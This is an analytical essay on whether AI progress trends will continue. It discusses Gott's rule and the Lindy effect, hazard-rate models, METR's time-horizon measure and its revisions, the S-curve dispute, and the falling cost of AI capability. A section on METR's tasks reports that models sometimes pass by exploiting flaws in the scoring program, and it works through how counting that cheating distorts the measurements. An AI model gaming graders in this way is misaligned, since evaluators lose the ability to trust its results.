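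Revenue from AI can let spending rise above a small share of GDP, but not above GDP. Carey concluded that the 2018 trend could continue for much more than a decade only if the economy grew about tenfold every year. At the current, slower pace, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion today to all of US GDP in about eight years. For spending to keep growing at this rate, AI would have to make the whole economy grow several-fold a year, which has never happened.

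The growth of computing power would slow before then rather than stop. If capital spending grew only 29% a year, as fast as the companies' cash flow has, and performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, the computing power they buy would still almost double every year.

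## Does a trend's age predict how long it will last?

To calculate when a trend will run into a spending limit, a forecaster needs to know something about what drives the trend. A forecaster who knows only the trend's age can use a popular rule, under which a trend that has lasted t years has an even chance of lasting at least t more.

### Gott's rule and the Lindy effect

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott thought of the rule at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the Wall was eight years old. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) quotes his account. Gott reasoned that he was visiting at a random time, so there was a 50% chance that he was seeing the Wall in the middle half of its existence. In that case, it would stand for at least another two years and eight months (if three quarters of its life had passed) and at most another 24 years (if a quarter had passed). The Wall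 came down 20 years after his visit. Gott published the argument in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). The Copernican principle is the idea that observers are unlikely to occupy a special place or, in this case, a special time.

Suppose a trend lasts T years in total, and a forecaster comes across it at a random moment, when its age is t. The fraction t/T is then equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least s more years if T is at least t + s, which means that t/T is at most t/(t + s). The probability is therefore

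P(lasting at least s more years, given age t) = t/(t + s)

When s equals t, this probability is one half, so the median remaining life equals the present age. A seven-year-old trend has a 50% chance of lasting at least 7 more years, a 25% chance of at least 21 more and a 10% chance of at least 63 more. Gott usually gives a 95% range for the remaining life, from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times that age. For the seven-year-old trend, the range is about nine weeks to 273 years.

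Under this formula, the median remaining life equals the trend's age, t, but very long lifetimes are likely enough to make the mean infinite. If we count at most H further years, the mean is t · ln(1 + H/t), which grows without limit as H increases. For a seven-year-old trend, it is 19 years if we stop counting after a century and 35 if we stop after a millennium.

This idea is also known as the Lindy effect, after a New York delicatessen where comedians discussed how long shows would run. Eliazar (2017), in *Lindy's Law*, describes it as the opposite of ageing, since expected remaining life increases with age. Some versions use the mean remaining life. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long signals from alien civilisations might last, makes this mean proportional to age and shows that the probability density of lifetimes must then fall as a power of the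 lifetime, with an exponent above 2. If the mean remaining life equals the age, the exponent is 3 and the chance of lasting s more years is the square of Gott's figure.

### Alexander's estimate for AI

Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) applies the rule to AI. Alexander agrees that nothing can grow forever, but objects to people who use the slogan "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids" (S-curves) as a reason to expect a slowdown now.

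He gives three examples of forecasters who predicted a flattening too early. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would level off, but they kept falling at the same pace. The International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly forecast that new solar installations would level off, but they kept growing. In early 2026, researchers fitted an S-curve to METR's data shortly before a new model exceeded it.

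Alexander chose these cases because the forecasts failed, so we can't use the cases to estimate how often predictions of a slowdown are wrong. Forecasters also make the opposite mistake. For example, the chip industry's planners didn't foresee the stall in clock speeds.

Alexander thinks the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand the process behind it. For anyone who treats AI as a complete mystery, he recommends the Lindy effect as the default. He dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote in May 2026, so he expects about seven more years. The chance that the trend ends within two years is

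1 − 7/(7 + 2) = 2/9 = 22%

He writes that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but elsewhere calls the same kind of estimate a median. The 22% chance of the trend ending within two years is correct only if seven years is the median. If seven years were the average, that chance would be 1 − (7/9)², or 40%, and the median would be only 2.9 years.

The result also depends on when the trend began. The next table gives three possible dates, with ages as of May 2026.

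| Start of the trend | Age in years | Chance of ending within 2 years | Chance of lasting 10 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, when AlexNet appeared | 14 | 12.5% | 58% |
| 2019, Alexander's date | 7 | 22% | 41% |
| April 2024, when progress sped up, according to Epoch AI | 2.1 | 49% | 17% |

The figures in the last row change quickly. If the faster trend still holds in December 2026, its chance of ending within the following two years will have dropped to 43%.

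Alexander says the relevant age is the time since the trend last changed shape. If progress did speed up in 2024, the trend that began in 2019 has already ended, and by his own definition the estimate should have been 49%. The earlier dates fit a broader question, such as whether AI will keep improving exponentially at some rate. The rule also doesn't distinguish speedups from slowdowns, so the 49% includes the chance that progress speeds up again.

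### Falling, constant and rising hazard rates

Under Gott's rule, the hazard rate is 1/t. A seven-year-old trend has a hazard of about 14% a year, and a 20-year-old trend only 5%. John D. Cook's blog post *The Lindy effect* (2012) contrasts this with radioactive atoms, whose hazard never changes, and with people, whose hazard rises as they get older. Caves gives a formula that covers all three shapes:

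λ(t) = (1/t) · (t/τ)^β

Here λ is the hazard rate at age t, τ is a typical time scale and β sets the shape. A β of 0 gives Gott's rule, 1 gives a constant hazard of 1/τ, and anything above 1 gives a rising hazard. Caves applied the formula to the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993, and set τ to 60 years, roughly a human lifetime. Gott's rule gives the journal a 50% chance of lasting another 123 years, while a constant hazard gives 13%. With a β of one half, the hazard falls more slowly than under Gott's rule, and the chance is 31%.

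The next table applies the formula to a seven-year-old trend. τ is also seven years, so the present hazard is 14% a year in every row.

| Hazard rate | Lasts 2 more years | Lasts 7 more years | Lasts 20 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/t (β = 0) | 78% | 50% | 26% |
| Constant (β = 1) | 75% | 37% | 6% |
| Rises in proportion to age (β = 2) | 72% | 22% | 0.1% |

A forecast for the next two years depends almost entirely on the trend's current chance of ending in a given year, but a 20-year forecast depends mainly on how that chance changes as the trend ages.

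A falling hazard makes sense if success strengthens a trend, as when a growing chip market pays for the next factory. A constant hazard makes sense if trends end because of outside events unrelated to their age, such as an oil shock. A rising hazard makes sense if progress uses something up, such as the wasted space on early chips.

Claims that the Lindy effect applies to technology are often about how long people keep using it. *Tail-behavior roadmap for sharp restart* (2020), for example, notes that the longer people have used a technology, the more likely they are to keep using it. That can be true of a technology that stopped improving long ago. Propeller aircraft still fly every day, although jets have held the speed record since 1945. So even good evidence that old technologies stay in use wouldn't show that old trends in performance continue at the same rate.

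### Caves's objection and the six old dogs

Caves, a physicist, argues that Gott's reasoning works only if the observer doesn't know the age. Of all the trends under way at a random moment, about half are in the first half of their lives. But once a forecaster learns that a trend is seven years old, the relevant comparison is with other trends that reached seven. If Q(t) is the share of trends that last at least t years, then

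P(lasting at least s more years, given age t) = Q(t + s)/Q(t)

This equals t/(t + s) for every age only if Q(t) is proportional to 1/t, which means lifetimes have no typical scale. Human lifetimes clearly have one, yet Gott's rule would give a woman on her 50th birthday a one-in-two chance of reaching 100 and a one-in-three chance of reaching 150.

In December 1999, Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to members of his department. For each of the six over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 at two-to-one odds that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott declined. By the time Caves (2008) returned to the subject in *Predicting future duration from present age*, all six dogs had died before reaching twice their 1999 ages.

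In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) replies that the oldest dogs are special by definition, and that the rule is meant for a random dog or for all 24 together. He also reports a larger test on the 313 world leaders in power on the day his 1993 paper appeared. By July 2003, the 95% range had been right for 295 of them and wrong for 17, with one undecided.

The test supports Gott's claim about whole groups. But the top of his range is about 1,500 times the bottom, so we can learn little from the result about whether the median is a good estimate for a particular leader, dog or trend. People are asking about AI because of what it has done so far, not because they picked it at random from a list of technologies, so Caves's version of the problem is the relevant one.

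Gott accepts that other data can improve on his rule. When Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, the rule predicted between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. Gott used the constitution's term limits and the records of earlier presidents to narrow this to between 226 and 2,796 days, and Clinton served 2,795 more days.

Gott also wouldn't use the rule at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because guests are there to see it begin. This exception may apply to the faster AI trend of 2024. Forecasters were already watching AI closely and would have noticed an acceleration soon after it began, however long it was going to last. If so, the trend's short age is weak evidence that it will end soon, and the 49% estimate may be too high.

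### Trends that people notice because they have lasted

It usually takes several years of data before anyone recognises a trend. This undermines the assumption that an observer is equally likely to arrive at any point in a trend's life. If a trend becomes recognisable only after d years, the random moment must fall between year d and the end, and Gott's argument gives

P(lasting at least s more years, given age t) = (t − d)/(t − d + s)

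If d is three years, the median remaining life of a seven-year-old trend is only four years, and the chance that it ends within two years rises from 22% to 33%.

A forecaster who knows how often trends break at each age doesn't need the correction. To forecast a seven-year-old trend, they only need to know what happened after year seven to other trends that lasted that long. Trends that failed in year two don't affect the forecast, so it doesn't matter if nobody recorded them.

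Another kind of selection is harder to correct. People are most likely to notice a trend when its growth has been unusually fast and smooth, which is usually partly luck. Growth will then tend to look slower and less regular over the next few years, even if the underlying trend hasn't changed.

### Limits and S-curves

Gott's rule seems to conflict with the fact that technologies get closer to their limits as they improve. If a trend grows steadily toward a fixed ceiling, the time it has left shrinks by a year every year, while Gott's rule adds a year to its median remaining lifetime. For example, if the largest technology companies' capital spending keeps growing by 78% a year, it will reach 20% of US GDP in about four years. Gott's rule gives any seven-year-old trend a 64% chance of lasting more than four more years, but a forecaster who knows about the ceiling should ignore this figure.

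The slogan about S-curves, by contrast, does not specify a ceiling. On the S-curve that describes how a technology spreads among its users, the growth rate has fallen by 1% when the technology reaches 1% of its ceiling, which is too little to detect in noisy data. The rate has fallen by a tenth at 10% of the ceiling and by half at 50%. If the measure originally doubled every year, it takes 6.6 years to rise from 1% of the ceiling to 50%, and the growth rate falls by less than a tenth during about the first half of that time. A curve that still looks exponential could therefore reach its midpoint in three years or in thirty years.

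A rough estimate of the ceiling is much more useful than the slogan, because even a tenfold error in the estimate barely changes the date by which a very fast trend must end. But if a successor technology arrives in time, performance at the same function can keep improving past the first technology's limit.

A rising hazard can produce the Lindy effect if nobody knows where the limit is. Someone who sets a kitchen timer for 30 minutes knows after 20 that ten remain. A visitor who doesn't know the setting should expect a longer wait if the timer has been ticking for 20 minutes than if it has been ticking for one, because 20 minutes rules out all the shorter settings. The visitor's estimate of the remaining time therefore grows even though the timer is getting closer to its end.

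### Uncertainty about the hazard rate

Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* that this works in general. The effect can appear even if every individual hazard is constant or rising, as long as the forecaster is unsure how large the hazard is. The longer a trend survives, the more likely it is to be one of the durable ones. Ord distinguishes this epistemic Lindy effect, which is a feature of rational estimates, from an empirical one, which researchers can test by measuring actual lifetimes. He considers the rule a good starting estimate when little other information is available.

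A forecaster who has some information can combine it with age. Suppose every trend has a constant hazard, but the rates differ between technologies and follow an exponential distribution with an average of 2.5% a year. This is close to the rough break rate from the table of observed breaks. The share of trends that last at least t years is then 40/(40 + t), and

P(lasting at least s more years, given age t) = (40 + t)/(40 + t + s)

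This is a Pareto distribution of the second kind. *The Median Residual Lifetime* proves that only distributions in this family have a median remaining life that rises in a straight line with age. In this example the median is 40 + t years, so a seven-year-old trend has a median remaining life of 47 years and a 4.1% chance of ending within two years. The start date now makes little difference to that chance, which is 3.6% for a start in 2012 and 4.5% for a start in April 2024.

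The drop from 22% to 4% comes entirely from the assumed 2.5%. Alexander's figure is therefore an estimate for someone who knows nothing about how often technology trends break. There is evidence about that, but it is biased and comes mostly from other industries. A forecaster who thinks AI is too different from those industries has a reason to move back towards 22%, but should also consider evidence about AI itself, such as the growth of its budgets.

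### What it would take to test the rule on technologies

Ord notes that experiments have confirmed the effect for some categories of things but not others. Gott cites a study of 2,256 world leaders in which time already spent in power was the best predictor of how much longer a leader would stay. The Santa Fe and MIT technology collections don't record when trends began and ended, so they can't directly show whether a trend becomes less likely to end in a given year as it ages.

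The table of observed breaks allows a crude check. If the count of years restarts after every break, trends broke five times in 272 series-years during their first 20 years (1.8% a year) and four times in 128 series-years after that (3.1% a year). The break rate does not show the steep fall with age that Gott's rule implies. But a difference this small could easily be due to chance, many of the trends began before their data did, and trends that broke early are probably missing from the table.

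*Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) shows how a better test could work, using facts in a database instead of technologies. It measures how long each fact lasts before a newer one replaces it, and fits a Weibull distribution to these lifetimes. The distribution's shape parameter determines whether the hazard, the rate at which surviving facts are replaced, falls with age (below 1), stays constant (1) or rises (above 1). In the Weibull fit, the hazard fell with age. A log-normal distribution, whose hazard rises and then falls, fitted the data better, but the falling phase covered most of the observed lifetimes.

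For technologies, researchers would need to apply one definition of a break to every series. They would also need each trend's start date, a sample that includes trends that ended early, and a method that treats unbroken trends as censored. They could then divide the number of breaks at each age by the number of trends that reached that age. A reader commenting on *Beethoven, The Beatles, and Beyoncé*, another post on Cook's blog, suggests similar actuarial work on programming languages. The reader counts COBOL as dead although banks still run it, which shows why researchers need to settle the definition before they count.

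Even with complete lifetimes, the test would also need about 60 breaks to distinguish a constant hazard from a slowly falling one with a Weibull shape of 0.8. The Santa Fe data would contain about half that many if 3% of trends broke each year.

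## Do AI capability measures behave like technology performance curves?

The break rates and forecast errors in the earlier sections come from series such as dollars per watt and cycles per second. They can inform a forecast of AI progress only if AI has a similar measure. Training compute qualifies, because it is a count of arithmetic operations. Capability, meaning what a model can do, is much harder to measure this way.

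Most of the historical series had three features in common. The functional unit stayed roughly the same for the whole period. The scale had a true zero and no ceiling, so percentages were meaningful. They are not meaningful for Celsius temperatures, where 20 °C is not twice as warm as 10 °C, because zero is only the freezing point of water. Most of the series, though not clock speed or the airspeed record, also included cost, so nobody could improve the figure simply by spending more. The table compares four AI measures on these features.

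| Measure | Constant unit | True zero | Ceiling | Includes cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | until someone corrects the questions | yes | 100% | no |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | no, the mix of tests changes | no | none in principle | no |
| Time horizon | partly, METR revises the tasks | yes | the longest tasks in the test set | no |
| Price of a fixed capability | while the test stays valid | yes | none | yes |

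### Benchmark scores flatten at 100%

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and the score is usually the percentage a model gets right. Suppose a model's odds of a correct answer, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, grow by a factor of about 2.7 every year. Starting from 5%, its score rises to 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% over the next six years. Progress seems to speed up for three years and then slow down for three, although the odds grew at the same rate throughout.

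Scores on Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, went through this whole curve in 14 months. The best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems when the set appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI published a corrected set of 43 problems in June 2026, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

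The score rose almost 20-fold, doubling every three months or so, but it can't double again. If someone recorded this as an exponential trend that broke in September 2026, the break would reflect the difficulty of the problems. The score also does little to distinguish between models far below the level of the test, since an early language model and a somewhat better one would both have scored zero.

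### An index without a natural zero

To follow progress for longer than one benchmark lasts, researchers have to link tests of different difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, using 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

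C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b determines how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The method finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the scores at once. It can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as enough other models were tested on both benchmarks.

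The predicted scores depend on C and D only through their difference, so adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the scores unchanged. Stretching the scale also leaves them unchanged if the values of α shrink in proportion. The researchers therefore had to choose a zero and a unit. They set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its α to 1.

On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which looks like a 66% improvement. Adding 10 to every value would make it 9%. The published index uses another scale again. A straight line on the index therefore means equal steps each year, not a constant percentage increase in capability.

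The closest equivalent to a percentage growth rate is the yearly change in the odds of a correct answer. Leading models gained an average of 0.55 units a year, which multiplies the odds by 1.7 a year on a benchmark with an α of 1 and by 3.0 on one with an α of 2. Because the growth rate depends on the benchmark's α, the index as a whole has no single growth rate.

Changes in slope are easier to interpret, just as we can say that a room is warming twice as fast as before when we measure in Celsius. When Ho and his co-authors allowed the trend one break, the best-fitting date was April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year before that and 0.689 afterwards, an increase by a factor of 1.95, slightly below the factor of 2 they had set for detecting an acceleration. Their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of cases, on average, when run on simulated data that had none.

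The estimated date of the break is also hard to explain. The researchers attribute the faster progress after September 2024 mainly to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview, that September, five months after the estimated break. Either the estimate is slightly off or something else had already sped up progress.

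Ho and colleagues also converted their scale into time horizons, which, unlike the scale, have a zero. Their formula gives the horizon in minutes as exp(3.69 · C − 4.58), with an R² of 0.85. The converted horizon doubled every 6.4 months before the break and every 3.3 months after it. These figures are close to METR's own, but they are only partly independent evidence because Ho and colleagues fitted the conversion to METR's horizons.

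In November 2026, a similar index produced another disputed break. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

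Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The published data are also consistent with part of the apparent acceleration being a one-off gain. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong commenter fitted a sudden jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, and this model also matched the data well.

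### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon comes closer to a physical scale because its unit is human working time. The calculation has four steps:

1. METR assembles a set of tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, the version of January 2026, has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from about a second to about 30 hours.
2. People with relevant skills do the tasks against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody tried a task or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates how long it would take.
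3. Each model attempts each task several times, usually eight, and either passes or fails.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the tasks.

In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) gives the curve as

p = σ(β · (ln h − ln t))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success are (h/t)^β, so they are even when t equals h. A model with a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, roughly the values for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, has an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 30% chance on a 48-hour task. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about 70 minutes.

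METR then plots the horizons of leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line. This line is a record envelope, since it uses only models that were the best of their time. The original analysis, published in March 2025, gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months. When METR (2026) revised the task set in January, the doubling time over the whole period changed little, but the recent trend became steeper.

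| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly changes partly because both versions use the old estimates for the three earliest models. The other rows differ mainly because METR changed the tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and updating 53. Although the models themselves hadn't changed, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the revised horizon is not quite the same quantity as before, whereas a watt of solar capacity means the same thing from year to year.

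### How precise are the horizons?

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in step 4. The fitting procedure had included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve too shallow. For strong models, which succeed at most of the tasks, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a greater task length, so their horizons were too long. Weak models' horizons were too short. The correction reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

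METR then tested how much other reasonable choices would change the results. The last column of the table converts each change into time, assuming that horizons double every 89 days.

| Change in method | Effect on recent 50% horizons | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the mistaken penalty | up to 20% lower | 29 days |
| Using other plausible curves | up to 35% lower | 55 days |
| Using only unpublished tasks (Opus 4.6) | 40% lower | 66 days |
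| Correcting for errors in task lengths | about 30% lower, very uncertain | 46 days |
| Counting no task as longer than 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower | 14 to 21 days |

A 40% error in a model's horizon can shift its position on the trend by only about two months. The slope is also fairly robust. If leading models' horizons had doubled every 89 days for two years and the last one turned out to be 40% lower, the average doubling time would rise to 98 days. The measure is therefore better evidence that progress has been fast than of how long a task a particular model can handle.

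In one test, METR changed Opus 4.6's data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Surprisingly, this lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can fit these failures only by becoming shallower, which also raises the success rate it predicts on long tasks. Removing the failures made the curve steeper and the estimated horizon shorter.

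The shortage of long tasks is a more serious limitation. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take a human eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only five of them. The other times are estimates, and METR expects 80% of them to be within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are the most likely to be too high, which makes the strongest models look better.

When a model solves most of the hardest tasks, METR cannot precisely estimate the task length at which the model's success rate drops to 50%. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 89 days, that range covers almost a year of progress. The point estimate was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was released two months earlier, but Lee notes that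 the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. The time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but any particular set of tasks limits how long a horizon METR can measure. In its progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) called even the expanded task set nearly saturated.

### Cheating and real work

Models sometimes pass a task by cheating, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. In January, METR changed or removed some tasks, partly because they made cheating easy, but it still has to decide how to score the cheating that remains. Suppose that on 16-hour tasks a model succeeds without cheating in 30% of attempts, cheats in 30% and fails in 40%. The next table shows the horizon implied by each way of scoring, using the curve above with a β of 0.6.

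| Scoring of attempts with cheating | Success rate at 16 hours | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 30% | 4 hours |
| Leave them out | 43% | 10 hours |
| Count them as successes | 60% | 31 hours |

The first and last rows differ by three doublings. In practice, the difference would be smaller, because results on tasks of other lengths limit how far the curve moves. They limit it less for the strongest models, because few tasks are hard enough for those models to fail. If models cheat more often as they improve, the scoring rule also changes the slope of the trend.

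The horizon refers to an amount of human labour, as METR (2026) explains in a note on the measure's limitations. People often misread it as the length of time an AI system can work on its own. A model may take a few minutes to finish a task that would take a person five hours, or fail at one that would take a person ten minutes.

The tasks are also unusual. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists limitations that METR itself had described. A program can score every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. He also objects that the human completion times come from a very small, unrepresentative group. An error that overstates all the human times by the same factor would shift the trend line without changing its slope. Unrealistic tasks matter more if models improve faster on them than on ordinary work.

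There is some evidence that AI capability measures behave like technology performance curves. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own use of AI. He found that the real research tasks models can complete are much shorter than METR's figures imply. OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. A few months of data from one company can't establish a different long-run rate, and employees may give better models harder work. But if the gap keeps growing, METR's doubling time will describe progress on only one kind of task, much as clock speed described only one feature of a processor.

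In its latest release, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), METR tries to address the shortage of long tasks and how artificial they are. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them clearly useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

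Growth apparently continued on tasks that a program can check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. That doubling time, about 110 days, is somewhat longer than January's 89 days but just over half the original seven months. The figures are second-hand and the task set has changed again, so the difference between 89 and 110 days doesn't show that progress slowed.

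### The dispute over an S-curve

Straight lines are not the only curves that fit METR's data. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that an S-curve describes them at least as well. METR had considered an S-curve but placed its inflection point, where growth in minutes per month stops increasing and begins to shrink, far in the future. Ge and his co-authors used 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted

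h = γ · σ(δ1 · d + δ2)

where h is the horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The best fit put the inflection on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

An S-curve of this form reaches half its ceiling at the inflection. On METR's old task set, which the researchers used, the leading models of April and July 2025 had time horizons of 94 and 109 minutes. The implied ceiling is about twice that, a little over 200 minutes, or about three and a half hours.

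The S-curve missed the data by about 5 minutes on average (root mean squared error), compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential. But this comparison favours the S-curve, because the researchers fitted it by minimising errors in minutes, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the time horizon. Overestimating GPT-5's horizon by 10% is an error of 14 minutes, while predicting twice the true horizon for the first GPT-4 is an error of only 5 minutes. A curve fitted in minutes therefore depends mostly on the latest few models and very little on the first five years, which contain most of the evidence for exponential growth. Ge and his co-authors acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that their curve has more parameters.

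They also proposed an explanation for why a slowdown might be near. In their second model, a horizon is the product of two components:

h = γ1 · base · (1 + γ2 · reasoning)

"Base" capability comes from a model's size and training data, and "reasoning" capability comes from training it to reason step by step. Each follows its own S-curve, and the reasoning curve applies only to reasoning models. The estimated inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, growth in base capability was already levelling off when reasoning arrived and kept the total rising. Exponential growth would continue only with another breakthrough of similar size, and the researchers leave open how likely that is.

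A version in which both components grow exponentially missed by 54 minutes on average, against 14 for the S-curves. That isn't good evidence against exponential growth, because METR's exponential is a special case of this version (with γ2 at zero) and missed by only 18 minutes. A more general model can't miss by more than its special case unless it was fitted to minimize something other than the size of the miss. This one was fitted to predict passes and failures on individual tasks.

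The mathematical argument also doesn't explain why METR's doubling times became shorter between 2019 and 2025. Ge and his co-authors prove that a product of several S-curves with staggered inflection points grows exponentially at first and eventually levels off. The percentage growth rate of that simplified product can only fall, because each component stops contributing to growth once it levels off. The fitted model can reproduce the acceleration because reasoning switches on partway through, but the theorem doesn't cover such a switch.

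Later models exceeded the S-curve's three-and-a-half-hour ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes (about 4.8 hours) on the old tasks, and Opus 4.6 had about 12 hours on the new ones. Even the lower end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6, 5 hours, is above the ceiling. This S-curve is the premature forecast from early 2026 that Alexander criticised in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*.

The original exponential, like the S-curve, underpredicted these results. Starting from GPT-5's revised horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025, a doubling every seven months would have reached 6.8 hours by February 2026, just over half the estimate for Opus 4.6. The interval around that estimate includes 6.8 hours, so this one model doesn't refute the seven-month trend.

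The two-component model did better than the simple S-curve at first because its projection stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levelled off. If the November reports of week-long tasks are right, that projection was also far too low. The researchers could reply that they never offered a rigorous forecast. They said they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026), but its abstract states the same aim and calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

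According to Alexander, anyone who claims to understand why AI progress will slow should have estimated quantities such as the growth of data centres and the rate of algorithmic improvement. The two-component model only partly meets this standard. It includes two sources of progress, but both depend only on the date, so no information about budgets, chips or research could have changed its forecast.

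Part of the disagreement is about which scale to use rather than about the models. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025), which Ge and his co-authors cite, shows that small gains in accuracy per step can produce exponential growth in the length of tasks a model can complete. If one mistake ruins a task, a model that gets 98% of steps right has an even chance of completing 34 steps in a row. At 99% the number is 69, and at 99.5% it is 138. Task length doubles each time while the gains in accuracy shrink, so the same models plateau on a plot of accuracy and improve exponentially on a plot of task length.

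### The price of a fixed capability

None of these capability measures includes cost, so a time horizon can rise because a model is better or because its developer spends more on each attempt. METR has proposed another measure, the expenditure horizon, that would distinguish the two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget and more expensive above it.

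METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on standardised hardware. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that human contributors spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. Only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 produced real improvements, of about 1% and 1.5%. With so few models, we can't extrapolate a trend yet.

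The contest's record times, however, form a traditional performance curve. The task and the hardware stay the same, and training time has a true zero. Since May 2024, 82 successive improvements have cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two, making training 33 times faster. If that took about two years, the time fell by a factor of 5.7, or 83%, each year. But the model is tiny and the contestants optimise for this one task, so training for large models may speed up at a different rate.

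Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the training compute large models need to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 6 a year. To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute, they needed to know how much capability a model gains from compute alone, but they had suitable data for only three families of Meta's LLaMA models. The estimates based on those families are factors of 4, 5 and 20 a year, with a range of 1 to about 50 when the uncertainty in each is included.

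The AI measure closest to the Santa Fe data is the price of a fixed level of performance. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Epoch AI tracked the lowest price of a model that reached each of several performance levels on six benchmarks. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, with a median of 50. The price of matching GPT-4's performance on a set of doctoral-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year.

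Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a much slower decline, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They attribute part of it to cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. After removing both effects, they estimate that better algorithms account for a factor of about 3 a year.

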